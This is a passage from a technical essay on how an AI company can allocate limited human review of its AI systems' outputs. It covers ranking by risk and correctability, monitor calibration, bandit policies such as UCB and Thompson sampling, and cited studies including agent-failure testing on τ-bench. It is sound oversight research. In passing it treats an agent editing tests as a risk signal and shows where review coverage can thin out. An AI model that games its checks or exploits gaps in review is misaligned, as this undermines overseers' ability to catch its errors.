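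|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files deleted, no backup | 0.95 | £800 | 0 | 5 | £0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer already sent | 0.60 | £20 | 0.25 | 3 | £1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Invoice not yet sent | 0.50 | £20 | 0.90 | 3 | £3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Code change not yet merged | 0.10 | £500 | 0.80 | 10 | £4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

With 13 minutes, a reviewer who chooses by value reads the code change and the invoice. These contain 0.6 errors on average, and reading them prevents £49 of expected harm. A reviewer who chooses by score reads the other two outputs and the invoice, which takes 11 minutes and leaves too little time for the code change. Those three contain about two errors on average, but reading them prevents only £12 of expected harm.

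Ranking by score is best for finding as many errors as possible, provided that reviews take about equally long. Ranking by uncertainty is best for training the monitor, and ranking by value is best for preventing harm. None of the three replaces random selection for measurement.

The formula gives the deleted files a value of zero because nobody can restore them. It leaves out what could be learned from the label about future outputs, which bandit policies are designed to account for.

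### Errors that reviewers cannot correct

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested whether accounting for correctability improves a review queue. Their formula has the same four parts as the one above, but they gave every review the same cost. They built 720 answers from two public datasets, one of questions about financial tables and text and the other of scientific claims. Half the answers had planted errors of five kinds, such as an altered number or a claim that overstates its scope.

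They used two main measures. The "wrong-answer exposure ratio" is the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews. "Post-repair residual exposure" also counts a reviewed wrong answer as exposed unless the evidence allows a single, mechanical correction, such as replacing a wrong number with the one in the table. With a budget of 20% of the answers, they found:

| Ranking | Wrong answers not reviewed | Wrong answers still exposed after repair |
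|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Highest risk | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| Highest review value | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| Best possible | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The near tie in the middle column was almost inevitable. There were 360 wrong answers and only 144 reviews, so even a perfect ranking would have left 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed. The two rankings differed in which wrong answers they selected. About 102 of those selected by value were repairable, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk. When the researchers reduced the share of wrong answers to 5%, closer to the 2.8% in the running example, the rankings still tied on errors reviewed. Exposure after repair was then 55.1% for value and 63.2% for risk.

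Value ranking did worse on another measure, the share of wrong answers left unreviewed when each is weighted by its severity. Park and colleagues found that this share was 66.8% for value ranking and 54.9% for risk ranking. The errors they rated most severe were conclusions that did not match the evidence, which they had also rated hard to correct. Leaving such errors unreviewed makes sense only if reviewers really can't do anything about them.

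The researchers set these correctability ratings by hand. When they raised both components of every rating by 0.2, value ranking lost its advantage: it left 88.8% of wrong answers exposed, compared with 88.1% for risk ranking. When they changed the ratings randomly by up to 0.3, value ranking still did better than risk ranking 84% of the time.

Their own pilot of 100 repairs casts doubt on the ratings. Repairs of mismatched conclusions succeeded 73% of the time, although the formula gave these errors a correctability of only 0.20 and the outcome measure treated them all as unrepairable. With a severity of 3, using 0.73 instead would raise their combined weight from 0.60 to 2.19 and move them from fourth to first among the five kinds of error. The outcome measure also doesn't count withholding a bad answer as a benefit. If a company holds outputs for approval, a reviewer can block one without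 knowing how to fix it, so s is the chance that she notices the error.

Social programmes face a similar problem, and *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) compares helping the people at highest risk with helping those who would benefit most. Targeting by benefit did better in simulations with accurate estimates of benefit, but real datasets often contained too little information for such estimates. An AI company would have the same difficulty estimating s, because it can learn how often reviewers correct an error only from the errors they have already found.

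### Testing a ranking with part of the budget

A company that isn't sure which ranking is better can use some of its reviews to find out. *PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) presents a way to do this for intrusion detectors, which label network traffic as harmless or as an attack. Reviewers look for wrong labels, usually by checking the ones the detector is least certain about. For a detector, this is the same as ranking by risk, because a label it is 55% sure of has an implied 45% chance of being wrong.

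The usual method misses confident mistakes, which are common when the traffic differs from the detector's training data, a condition known as distribution shift. Tao and Jiang therefore propose an alternative ranking that looks for labels that are unusual given the labels of connected items. With a budget of 1,000 reviews, their method, PairAudit, tests the alternative as follows:

1. It takes the 1,000 items that the usual method would review and marks the 333 that the alternative ranks lowest. It then proposes the alternative's top 333 items from outside the 1,000 as replacements.
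2. It pairs each replacement with a marked item. People review both items in 25 randomly chosen pairs, which uses 50 reviews.
3. It counts how often only the replacement was an error and how often only the marked item was. From these counts it estimates the probability that swapping the remaining items would correct more errors.
4. It makes the swap if that probability is at least 95% and at least three pairs differed, and rejects it if the probability is below 5%. Otherwise people review more pairs, up to about half the budget, and PairAudit rejects the swap if the answer is still unclear.

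All the test reviews count towards the 1,000. The researchers ran PairAudit on four security datasets, each with one type of attack left out of the detector's training, and on a network of physics co-authors where the alternative ranking performs badly. The table gives the average number of errors corrected with the same budget. Trust Score, an older ranking, compares an item's distance from known examples of its predicted class with its distance from examples of other classes.

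| Dataset and missing class | Least certain first | PairAudit | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW, Fuzzers | 225 | 328 | 201 |
| CICIDS, Hulk | 1,098 | 1,887 | 1,984 |
| X-IIoTID, RDOS | 440 | 781 | 399 |
| TON, XSS | 383 | 463 | 550 |
| Physics co-authors | 1,120 | 1,097 | 916 |

The test used 5% to 7% of the budget, and the swap passed it in every run on the security datasets. On the physics network the swap always failed. Testing there lost 23 corrections, whereas swapping without a test would have lost 257. Trust Score beat PairAudit on two datasets and did worse than the usual method on three. No ranking was best on every dataset, which is a good reason to test before switching.

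Tao and Jiang chose the datasets retrospectively, gave every error the same weight and assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. Errors were also common: in the security tasks, they made up between 9% and 40% of the items the usual method selected. Such a test needs more reviews when errors are rare, because most pairs then contain no error. If 8% of the replacements and 4% of the marked items were errors, only about 11% of pairs would differ. A company would then need about 26 pairs, or 52 of its 200 weekly reviews, to expect the minimum of three differences.

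### Spreading oversight by water-filling

Ranking can put the whole budget into one stream. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives a more even allocation called water-filling, a name from communications engineering, where engineers use a method of that name to divide power between channels. Let σ be an AI system's success rate on a type of task before anyone corrects its work, and let α be the share of that task that an organisation gives to the system under supervision. Azevedo minimises the total of α²/√(σ(1 − σ)) over all task types, while requiring a minimum amount of successful work. The solution, up to a cap on each task, is

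α ∝ σ√(σ(1 − σ)).

The value of one more review is highest when the success rate is 75% and falls towards zero for tasks the system nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

If the company from the running example used this rule to divide its 200 reviews, it would do about 17 in stream A, 37 in B, 52 in C and 94 in D. It would find nine errors a week on average, compared with 5.6 from an even split and 16 from putting all 200 into D. But α is an amount of work given to the AI system, not a number of reviews, so the rule solves a different problem from the company's.

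The paper's separate rule for prioritising reviews ranks tasks by 1/(σ(1 − σ)). This expression is smallest at a success rate of 50% and grows without limit towards 0% and 100%, so the company would review stream A first, where only one output in 500 is an error. This contradicts Azevedo's description of the rule as concentrating review on the most uncertain outcomes.

Water-filling spreads oversight evenly because its cost function squares α, so doubling the oversight of one task quadruples its cost. This is doubtful for reviews, since 100 reviews in stream D take about twice as long as 50. Azevedo acknowledges that a cost proportional to α would instead give a knapsack-like selection. The rule also needs each task's success rate before correction, which a company lacks under censored feedback. The evidence for the theory comes mostly from simulations that share its assumptions, with no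 comparison against bandit policies or other strong alternatives.

A better argument for spreading reviews across streams is that, if reviewers start with the most valuable outputs in a stream, each further review there is worth less than the one before. The company should then move reviews between streams until the last minute spent in each prevents the same amount of harm. Ranking individual outputs by value per minute already does this, without a squared cost.

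### Calibration

All of these calculations treat the monitor's score as a probability. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of errors, so that about 30% of the outputs scored 0.3 are errors. Miscalibration affects each ranking differently:

- Ranking by score still works if the distortion is the same everywhere, because the order doesn't change. It fails if the distortion varies between streams. If code changes scored 0.4 are errors 10% of the time and customer answers scored 0.3 are errors 25% of the time, the company reviews the code changes first and finds fewer errors.
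- Ranking by uncertainty fails even if the order is right. If outputs scored 0.9 are in fact errors half the time, the company overlooks the labels that would teach the monitor most.
- Ranking by value can also fail when the order is right. Take two equally correctable outputs, one with a 10% chance of doing £100 of harm and one with a 2% chance of doing £400. Their expected harms are £10 and £8. If the monitor scores them 0.20 and 0.10, the estimates become £20 and £40, and the company reviews the wrong one first.

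A badly calibrated score also makes the volume of review unpredictable. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used eight configurations of GPT-4o to sort 1,200 British parliamentary questions by topic, and tested a rule that sends any answer with a score below 0.99 to a person. Accuracy varied only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but the share of answers sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. For the company's 10,000 weekly outputs, that range would mean between 90 and 4,100 reviews a week.

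In the configuration that flagged 0.9%, the model reasoned before answering, and nearly all its scores were close to 1, even when its label disagreed with the human label. Yorke warns that the procedure may have taken the score from a point before the final answer. That makes the result poor evidence about the model's confidence, but a company could easily make the same mistake in its own monitor.

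Ranking outputs better does not make up for poor estimates of how likely each one is to be wrong. Yu and colleagues studied a classifier that predicts whether a stretch of the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. They assumed that avoiding a missed warm day is worth 100 reviews and avoiding a false alarm is worth three. With perfect reviewers, a prediction of "cool" is worth checking if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, while a prediction of "warm" is worth checking only if that chance is above 33%.

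Yu and colleagues' purpose-built risk estimator ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, scoring 0.889 against 0.869 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Yet using it led to a higher loss, 0.567 review units a day against 0.416, and sent 44% of days for review instead of 31%. The estimator had to estimate risks near 1% after training on 1,195 days, of which only about 98 were errors. They had already calibrated it with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to observed error rates.

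A company can recalibrate its monitor in the same way, but it needs labels from the whole range of scores, which a top-k rule does not provide. Checking low scores also takes many labels. Among 300 randomly chosen outputs scored 0.01, the company would expect three errors if the score is accurate and nine if the true rate is 3%. Reviewing those 300 outputs would take all of its review capacity for a week and a half.

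## UCB and Thompson sampling across streams of outputs

In the running example, a bandit policy chooses one of the company's four streams for each review and receives a reward of 1 for each error found. The company draws the output at random from the chosen stream. For each stream, let n be the number of reviews so far, s the number of errors found, and p̂ = s/n the observed error rate. Let t be the index of the current review, counted across all four streams.

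### Epsilon-greedy

The simplest way to stop a greedy policy from permanently abandoning a stream is to make it sometimes choose at random. Epsilon-greedy picks a random stream with probability ε and otherwise picks the stream with the highest p̂.

With ε at 0.1, about 20 of the company's 200 weekly reviews go to random streams, about five to each. If the company has wrongly settled on stream C, it will find an error in D after about two and a half weeks on average, and D will then usually overtake C.

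The drawback of epsilon-greedy is that its random reviews never stop. Even after the company has settled on D, it catches about one fewer error a week than it would by reviewing only D, so regret grows in proportion to time. Epsilon-greedy also spreads its random reviews evenly, so a stream with 10,000 clean reviews gets as many random reviews as a stream with ten.

### UCB1 and KL-UCB

Upper confidence bound policies explore where the evidence is thin. UCB1, the best-known of them, gives each stream the index

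p̂ + √(2 ln t / n)

and reviews an output from the stream with the highest index. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as a stream accumulates reviews and grows slowly with t, so a neglected stream eventually returns to the top.

Suppose each stream has had ten reviews, which found one error in stream C and none in the others. C's UCB1 index is 0.96 and the others' are 0.86, so C gets the next review. If the next three reviews of C find no errors, its index drops below the others and UCB1 selects another stream.

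UCB1's bonus is too large for this job because it has to be safe for any reward between 0 and 1. Labels vary much less in a stream with a 1% error rate than in one with a 50% error rate, but both streams get the same bonus after the same number of reviews. With 50 reviews in each stream at the end of the first week, the bonus is 46 percentage points, while the true error rates of A and D differ by only 7.8, so UCB1 still splits reviews almost evenly.

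KL-UCB, which Garivier and Cappé introduced in 2011, uses a bound designed for yes-or-no outcomes. In its usual practical form, a stream's index is the largest rate q, at or above p̂, for which

n × [ p̂ ln(p̂/q) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − q)) ] ≤ ln t.

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a true rate of q would explain an observed rate of p̂. For a stream with no errors so far, the index simplifies to 1 − t^(−1/n). In the same example, KL-UCB gives C an index of 0.50 and the others 0.31. C keeps the highest index for eight or nine error-free reviews instead of three.

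This makes a large difference over a year. The table gives rough figures, calculated as if each stream's observed rate always equalled its true rate and each label arrived before the next choice.

| Policy | Errors found in the first week | Errors found in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 5.6 | 291 |
| UCB1 | 6.5 | 570 |
| KL-UCB | 9.6 | 800 |
| Stream D only | 16 | 832 |

*Bandit Allocational Instability* (Chen and Lu, 2026) summarises the main published guarantees on how fast regret grows. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that, for a fixed set of error rates, the smallest achievable regret grows like the logarithm of T, the total number of reviews. If a policy is instead judged on the worst set of rates for each T, its regret is at least of order √T. UCB1, KL-UCB and Thompson sampling all come close to both limits.

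These guarantees describe the long run, and a review budget may run out before then. The original bound for UCB1, from 2002, is 8 ln T times the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior streams, plus a small constant, where Δ is how far a stream's error rate falls below the highest. For the company's 10,400 reviews in a year, the bound guarantees that UCB1 will find at most about 3,200 fewer errors than reviewing only D would. Reviewing only D would find 832, so the bound would hold even if UCB1 found none.

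Logarithmic regret also has a drawback if error rates can change, because a policy must almost stop reviewing streams that look good to achieve it. After a year, KL-UCB would review stream B about once every two weeks. If a model update then raised B's error rate to 20%, the company would take about ten weeks on average to find an error in B's outputs, while B produced 500 errors a week.

### Thompson sampling

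Thompson sampling represents what the company knows about each stream as a probability distribution over its error rate. The usual choice for yes-or-no labels is a Beta distribution. The policy works as follows:

1. Start each stream at Beta(1, 1), which treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
2. After each review, add 1 to the stream's first number if the output was an error, and 1 to its second number if it was fine.
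3. Before each new review, draw one random value from each stream's distribution.
4. Review an output from the stream with the highest draw, and repeat.

A stream with ten clean reviews has the posterior Beta(1, 11), with a mean of 8.3%. One error in ten reviews gives Beta(2, 10), with a mean of 16.7%. Greedy compares the observed rates, 0% and 10%, and never picks the clean stream. Thompson sampling picks it whenever its draw is higher, which happens with probability

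(10 × 11) / (21 × 22) = 0.238, or about 24%.

The flat starting distribution has a mean of 50%, far above the company's true base rate of 2.8%. But if each stream starts at Beta(1, 35), whose mean equals that base rate, the probability is still 25%. The probability depends mainly on how much more evidence of errors one stream has than the other.

When three of the four streams are clean and one has a single error, Thompson sampling has a 54% chance of choosing the stream with the error next and a 15% chance of choosing each clean stream. As labels come in, the distributions narrow and the policy explores less. A stream with 500 clean reviews rarely produces a draw as high as 8%.

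Sellke and Valiant (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, count a review as a mistake if it goes to any stream other than the best one. They prove that, for any number of reviews, Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes as any other policy, on average over the prior. This confirms a conjecture from 2014, and the factor of two cannot be lowered. They credit the proof to an early version of GPT-5.6.

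The factor of two is easy to see for a single choice. Suppose that, on current evidence, stream C has a 90% chance of having the highest error rate and D has a 10% chance. Picking C is wrong 10% of the time. Thompson sampling picks C with probability 90% and D with probability 10%, so it is wrong 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, just under twice as often. The difficult part of the proof is showing that later choices don't make the ratio worse, even though Thompson sampling may have collected different labels by then.

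The theorem requires each stream's evidence to be independent of the others' and each stream to change only when someone reviews it. A model update breaks the second condition. The theorem also counts every mistake equally, so a review in C is as bad as one in A, although C has ten times A's error rate. Twice the minimum number of mistakes can still be a lot, because even the best policy often picks the wrong stream when two have nearly the same error rate.

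### Harm weights

If errors do more harm in some streams than in others, the company can weight each stream's rewards by h, the harm an error does in that stream. Thompson sampling then picks the stream with the highest h × θ, where θ is the random draw. UCB multiplies the whole index by h, including the bonus. To account for correctability and reviewing time too, the company can replace h with the harm that finding an error would prevent per minute of review.

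Weighting errors by harm changes how long a policy keeps reviewing a stream in which it has found no errors. Suppose again that an error in stream A does 100 times the harm of an error in D, so an average review is worth 0.2 in A and 0.08 in D. After n clean reviews in A, the average draw for its error rate is 1/(n + 2). Multiplied by 100, this stays above D's 0.08 until n reaches about 1,250.

If the weight is right, reviewing A for this long is sensible, because 1,250 reviews would turn up at least one error about 92% of the time. But if A's errors are no worse than D's, the company uses more than six weeks of its review budget to find two or three errors instead of 100. The labels can't correct a wrong weight, because they show how often a stream goes wrong but not how harmful its errors are.

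### Batches and delayed labels

The figures so far assume that the company knows each label before it chooses the next output. In practice it might choose all 200 outputs on Monday and get the labels by Friday.

Plain UCB handles this badly because its indices don't change until labels arrive, so the stream with the highest index on Monday gets all 200 reviews. In the example with one error in C, UCB1 would give C all of the week's reviews. The next Monday, C's index would be about 0.25 and the others' above 1, so all the reviews would go to one of the others. D could wait until the fourth week for reviews.

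Thompson sampling makes a new draw for every review, so it spreads the batch across streams even with the same posteriors. On average it would send 108 reviews to C and about 31 to each of the other streams. It would find 5.0 errors, against 4 for UCB1. More importantly, it would have a more than 90% chance of finding at least one error in D, after which D would compete properly for reviews.

Delayed review results still distort Thompson sampling. Its distributions stay wide while results are pending, so it keeps exploring a stream even when the reviews already under way will provide enough information about it.

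In *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe how they handled delayed results when they designed Greece's border testing for COVID-19. Laboratories took 24 to 48 hours to return results, and thousands more samples were taken at the border in that time. Their solution, which they call a certainty-equivalent update, updates the posterior as if each pending test had returned its expected result. If a stream has a Beta(a, b) posterior with mean r, each pending review adds r to a and 1 − r to b, which narrows the distribution without changing its mean.

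For example, adding the expected results of 30 pending reviews changes a stream from Beta(1, 11) to Beta(3.5, 38.5). The mean stays at 8.3%, but the standard deviation falls from 7.7 to 4.2 percentage points, so high draws become less common. The company would replace the expected results with the real labels when they arrived. Bertsimas and Mersereau proposed a related technique for UCB in 2007.

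Bastani and colleagues show the effect with data from 1 September 2020, when 2.89 per thousand travellers from one country were infected, compared with 0.54 per thousand from another. When the algorithm ignored pending tests, it tested more than half of the travellers from the safer country and only about 30% of those from the riskier one. With the update, it tested nearly everyone from the riskier country and very few from the safer one.

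### Eva, the Greek border-testing system

That border system, called Eva, provides evidence from a large deployment. It ran at 40 ports of entry from 6 August to 30 October 2020. Each day in August and September, it handled travellers from about 41,830 households and 5,400 tests. It tested about 17% of arrivals. Greece learned whether a traveller without symptoms was infected only if it tested that traveller, so its labels were censored in the same way as those of an AI company that reviews only some of its outputs.

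Each day, Eva worked through four steps:

1. Households filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving their country and region of origin, ages and sexes.
2. Eva grouped travellers into types and estimated how common infection was in each type from recent tests.
3. It allocated the day's tests among types, within the testing capacity of each port.
4. Laboratories returned the results, which updated the estimates.

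The types correspond to streams, and the team had to decide how finely to divide them. Using every combination of age group, sex and region would have created more than 500,000 types for 5,400 tests a day. Bastani and colleagues therefore started with countries and split off a region only if its results differed clearly from those of the rest of its country. Over the summer, this produced a handful of regional types and none based on age or sex. A company that gave each customer and task its own stream would face the same shortage of labels.

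Infections were rare, at around 0.2%, so even a country's raw results were unreliable. The team used empirical Bayes estimation, which fits a starting Beta distribution to the results from all types and then updates it for each type. The more tests a type has, the more its estimate depends on its own results rather than the overall average. Measured by squared error, the raw rates were less accurate than estimating zero for every type.

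Eva allocated tests using an optimistic Gittins index. A Gittins index is a single number for each arm that combines the expected reward of the next trial with the value of the information it would provide. The "optimistic" version is an approximation that is easier to compute, and Eva's used a lookahead of only one day because old results soon became useless. The team preferred it to Thompson sampling partly because it gave officials a fixed number for each type that they could inspect, with no random draws. Some officials at first considered exploratory tests wasteful, but charts with wide confidence intervals helped persuade them that a type with a moderate estimate might be riskier than it looked.

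Eva found about 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have found in August and September, and 1.36 times as many in October. At an infection rate of 0.2%, 5,400 random tests a day would find about 11 infected people, while Eva would find about 20 at the higher ratio. Compared with policies that allocated tests by a country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests, Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections in the peak months, but only 1.09 to 1.14 times as many off-peak.

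These gains are counterfactual estimates. Greece did not run a random policy alongside Eva, so Bastani and colleagues estimated how many infections such a policy would have caught with the same number of tests. This requires a good estimate of how common infection was among untested travellers. Eva's exploration helped by keeping some tests for every type of traveller. But if the tested travellers of a type differed from the untested ones, the estimated gain would be inaccurate.

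Eva is still better evidence than a simulation, because it faced real changes in infections and real laboratory delays. The comparison with published statistics is more useful for an AI company, which will usually have some idea of which streams are risky. In that comparison, learning from recent labels increased the number of infections found by roughly a quarter to a half at the peak, and by much less off-peak. However, a laboratory test is more consistent than a person reading a long transcript.

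### Streams that run out

Standard bandit theory assumes that an arm never runs out. This assumption is harmless for the company's streams, because they each have 2,500 outputs a week and the budget is only 200 reviews. It would matter if the company split stream D into 50 arms, one for each customer, with 50 outputs each. The budget could then cover every output from four customers, and the best policy would be to review all the outputs from the customer with the highest error rate, then move to the next highest.

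In a small stream, finding an error also leaves noticeably fewer to find. If a customer has 50 outputs that contain four errors, and the first 20 reviews find all four, the remaining 30 are clean. The Beta model would still estimate that about 23% of them are errors. A model of drawing without replacement avoids this by accounting for what is left.

Sellke and Valiant prove their guarantee for drawing without replacement, where the best stream is the one with the largest share of errors overall. That definition doesn't quite match the company's aim, since a stream can still count as the best after reviewers have found all its errors. A practical policy should estimate how many errors remain among the unreviewed outputs, and skip a stream once all its outputs have been reviewed. Eva followed the second, simpler part of this rule by giving each test to the type with the highest index among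 those that still had untested travellers.

### Finding an agent's failures with 50 trials

In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) tested bandit policies as a way to find an AI agent's most damaging failures before deployment with as few test runs as possible. The agent, built on GPT-4o, handled requests from a simulated airline customer in τ-bench, a public benchmark for agents that use tools. The 70 scenarios included cancelling a booking and changing a flight.

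The researchers recorded 824 trials, between 6 and 17 for each scenario. A program marked a trial as a failure by comparing the agent's actions and the final state of the airline's database with a reference solution. The researchers then replayed the recorded trials to each policy. Whenever a policy chose a scenario, it received that scenario's next unused result. They repeated this 30 times with the trials in different orders.

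Each scenario had a fixed impact score:

- 5 if it called for an irreversible action
- 4 if it changed data and involved a payment or a confirmation
- 3 if it changed data without either
- 1 if it only looked up information

A failure earned the policy its scenario's impact score, and a success earned nothing. The researchers compared six policies:

- **Uniform** went round the scenarios in a fixed order.
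- **Random** chose among scenarios with trials left.
- **Failure-rate** was epsilon-greedy with ε at 0.1. It treated an untried scenario as if it always failed.
- **Risk-aware** did the same but multiplied the failure rate by the impact score.
- **Arm-only Thompson sampling** multiplied a draw from each scenario's Beta distribution by the impact score.
- **Contextual Thompson sampling** also used a prediction based on known features of the scenario, such as whether it involved a payment.

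The contextual version fits a logistic regression to all the results so far and treats the regression's prediction as two imaginary trials. If the regression predicts a 70% chance of failure for an untried scenario, that scenario starts at Beta(2.4, 1.6) instead of Beta(1, 1). After five or ten real trials, the prediction has little influence.

The table shows each policy's total impact as a percentage of the oracle's. The oracle was given the result of every recorded trial in advance and selected the most damaging failures first.

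| Policy | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Random | 23.9% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 82.4% |
| Failure-rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Risk-aware | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Arm-only Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Contextual Thompson sampling | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

At 50 trials, contextual Thompson sampling found about 3.5 times as much impact as uniform testing. Most of that gain came from two simpler steps. Returning to scenarios that had failed raised the score from 25% to 67%, and adding the impact scores raised it to 82%. Contextual Thompson sampling added the last four percentage points.

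The ranking of the better policies depended on the budget. At 100 trials, the risk-aware heuristic was slightly ahead of contextual Thompson sampling, although the difference could have been chance. At 300 trials it was well behind, because it kept making one choice in ten at random while Thompson sampling explored less as evidence accumulated. Context gave a statistically clear advantage over arm-only Thompson sampling at 50 and 100 trials, but not at larger budgets. Removing the four features that determined the impact score made no clear difference at any budget, so the advantage of using context didn't come simply from counting impact twice.

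Uniform testing used 34.2% of its first 50 trials on the 24 scenarios with no recorded failures, compared with 2.8% for contextual Thompson sampling. By 700 trials, the adaptive policies were using 21% to 24% of their trials on those scenarios, because they had run out of trials in the scenarios that did fail.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also report that contextual Thompson sampling found five times as much impact per dollar at 50 trials. The costs are tiny, about 7 cents against 10, and cover only the simulated customer, not running the agent.

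An AI company should not expect gains this large from its review queue, because failures were common in the experiment. Judging by the cost figures, about 350 of the 824 trials (42%) failed. With 50 trials, contextual Thompson sampling found about 44 failures and uniform testing about 22. When a scenario fails most of the time, one or two trials are enough to identify it. Stream D, by contrast, often shows no errors in ten reviews, and even when the company knows that D is the worst stream, 92% of its reviews there find no error.

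The scenarios were also repeatable, so a policy could run the same faulty cancellation ten times and collect the impact score each time, whereas reviewing the same transcript ten times finds only one error. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure. An organisation that wants a list of distinct faults to fix would need a reward that falls each time the same fault is found.

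A program labelled the results using reference solutions, which human reviewers of real outputs don't have. The 30 replays reordered the same 824 results, so the significance tests can't show whether the rankings would hold for a newer agent or another type of work. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury make no claim beyond the airline domain, and they warn that a scenario with few trials is unexamined and should not count as safe.

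### Different allocations from identical runs

Two companies with the same outputs and the same policy can end up reviewing very different streams. Chen and Lu ran 20,000 simulations of Thompson sampling, each with 5,000 trials on two identical arms that had a 50% chance of a reward. The number of trials that went to the first arm spanned almost the whole range from 0 to 5,000.

Early luck causes this. If the first arm happens to do well at the start, it gets more trials, which leaves fewer trials in which the other arm's poor record could improve. If one arm were really better, later results would shift the allocation towards it, but there is no such correction when the arms are equal.

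Chen and Lu measure the effect by allocation variability, S, the standard deviation of the number of trials an arm receives out of T, taken for the arm where it is largest. They compare S with the regret, R, taking both at their worst over the possible reward rates. They prove that R × S must grow at least as fast as T^(3/2) for any policy whose average regret per trial shrinks to zero. A policy with the lowest possible order of regret, √T, must therefore have variability of order T, the largest order possible. Roughly, halving the variability at least doubles the worst-case regret.

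The reason is that a policy can't distinguish two equal arms from two that differ slightly. To keep regret low, it must move quickly away from a slightly worse arm. Noise in the results will sometimes make one of two equal arms look slightly worse, and the policy then moves away from it just as quickly.

A company can choose a point on this trade-off by changing the bonus in UCB1. Chen and Lu replace √(2 ln t) with a function f(t) that can grow faster, which makes the policy explore more. Worst-case regret is then at most of order √T × f(T), and variability is at most of order T ln T / f(T). If f(t) is t^(1/4) × ln t, both bounds grow roughly like T^(3/4). An even split has no variability but involves no learning. The theorem is about the long run, so it doesn't give the size of the effect in a week of 200 reviews.

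The number of errors found varies much less than the allocation of reviews between streams. If two streams have the same error rate, a review in either is equally likely to find an error, so a company that only wants to find errors loses nothing by favouring one. The large-sample results are consistent with this, since the worst-case standard deviation of regret stays near order √T whatever the level of exploration.

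The variation does matter to people whose work is under review. Suppose streams B and C, with error rates of 1% and 2%, came from two teams' agents. A hundred reviews of each would find, on average, one error in B and two in C, so the stream that looks worse in the first week is often the better one. A bandit policy might then review one team's agent several times as often as the other's for weeks. A manager who took the number of reviews as evidence of risk would be misled, because much of the difference would be due to chance.

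Uneven allocation also undermines the usual confidence intervals, which treat the number of reviews as fixed in advance. One standard way to justify these intervals for bandit data requires each arm's number of trials to settle close to a predictable value. Chen and Lu prove that no policy with the lowest possible order of regret meets this condition for every set of reward rates. UCB1 does meet it, but so slowly that the distribution of simulated averages still differed substantially from the expected bell curve after 100,000 trials. The company would need almost ten years to complete that many reviews.

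## Choosing individual outputs by their features as behaviour changes

A stream can mix outputs with very different error rates. If half the outputs in stream D have a 15% error rate and the other half 1%, the stream's rate is 8%, and a policy that draws at random within D uses about half its reviews on outputs that are rarely wrong. The company can't solve this by making each output its own arm. It would have 10,000 arms and only 200 reviews, and it would have nothing more to learn about an arm after reviewing it once.

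The company can fit one model that estimates the probability of error from an output's features. A feature is any recorded fact about the output, such as its monitor score, the model version or whether the agent edited a test. Each label then changes the estimate for every output with similar features. Twenty yes-or-no features have over a million combinations, but a model with one weight per feature and a base rate has 21 numbers to estimate. Bandit problems with features are called contextual bandits.

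*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) compares the two approaches on simulated insurance claims, in which the probability of fraud fell smoothly from 50% to about 0.25% as one characteristic changed. Thompson sampling with 50 separate arms soon learned the high rates, but its estimates of the low ones were still poor after 1,000 investigations. A shared logistic model learned the whole curve. It had an advantage that a real company would lack, because it used the same formula that had generated the data.

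### Logistic Thompson sampling

A logistic model adds up a score z = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …, where the x's are features and the θ's are weights, and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Thompson sampling with this model works as follows:

1. Represent current knowledge of the weights as a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ.
2. For each review, draw one set of weights from that distribution.
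3. Use those weights to calculate every waiting output's probability of error, and review the highest.
4. When the label y arrives (1 for an error, 0 for fine), update the distribution:

Σ_new = (Σ⁻¹ + p(1 − p)xxᵀ)⁻¹ and μ_new = μ + Σ_new x(y − p).

Here p is the probability computed from the mean weights before the label arrived, and x is the list of features, starting with a 1 for the base rate. The update is approximate because the exact posterior isn't normal.

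Suppose the only feature is whether the agent edited a test. The base-rate weight starts with a mean of −3.5 (a 2.9% error rate) and a variance of 0.25. The weight for editing a test starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A reviewer then finds an error in an output where the agent edited a test. The two means move to −3.27 and 0.94, which raises the estimated error rate to 8.9% for outputs with an edited test and 3.7% for all others. If the output had been correct, the estimate for outputs with an edited test would have fallen only from 2.9% to 2.8%. After the error, outputs without an edited test still rank higher in 17% of draws, so the policy keeps exploring.

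The company can use this update even though it chose which outputs to review. Revelas and colleagues prove that the selection rule cancels out of Bayes' formula if it depends only on recorded features and past labels. It doesn't cancel if someone chooses a transcript because of unrecorded information, such as a remark from a coworker.

### Linear UCB

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) introduced LinUCB, which fits a straight line instead of a logistic curve. The original keeps separate estimates for each news article, but a company choosing outputs to review would share one set across all of them:

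1. Start with a matrix A equal to the identity matrix and a vector b of zeros.
2. Estimate the weights as θ̂ = A⁻¹b.
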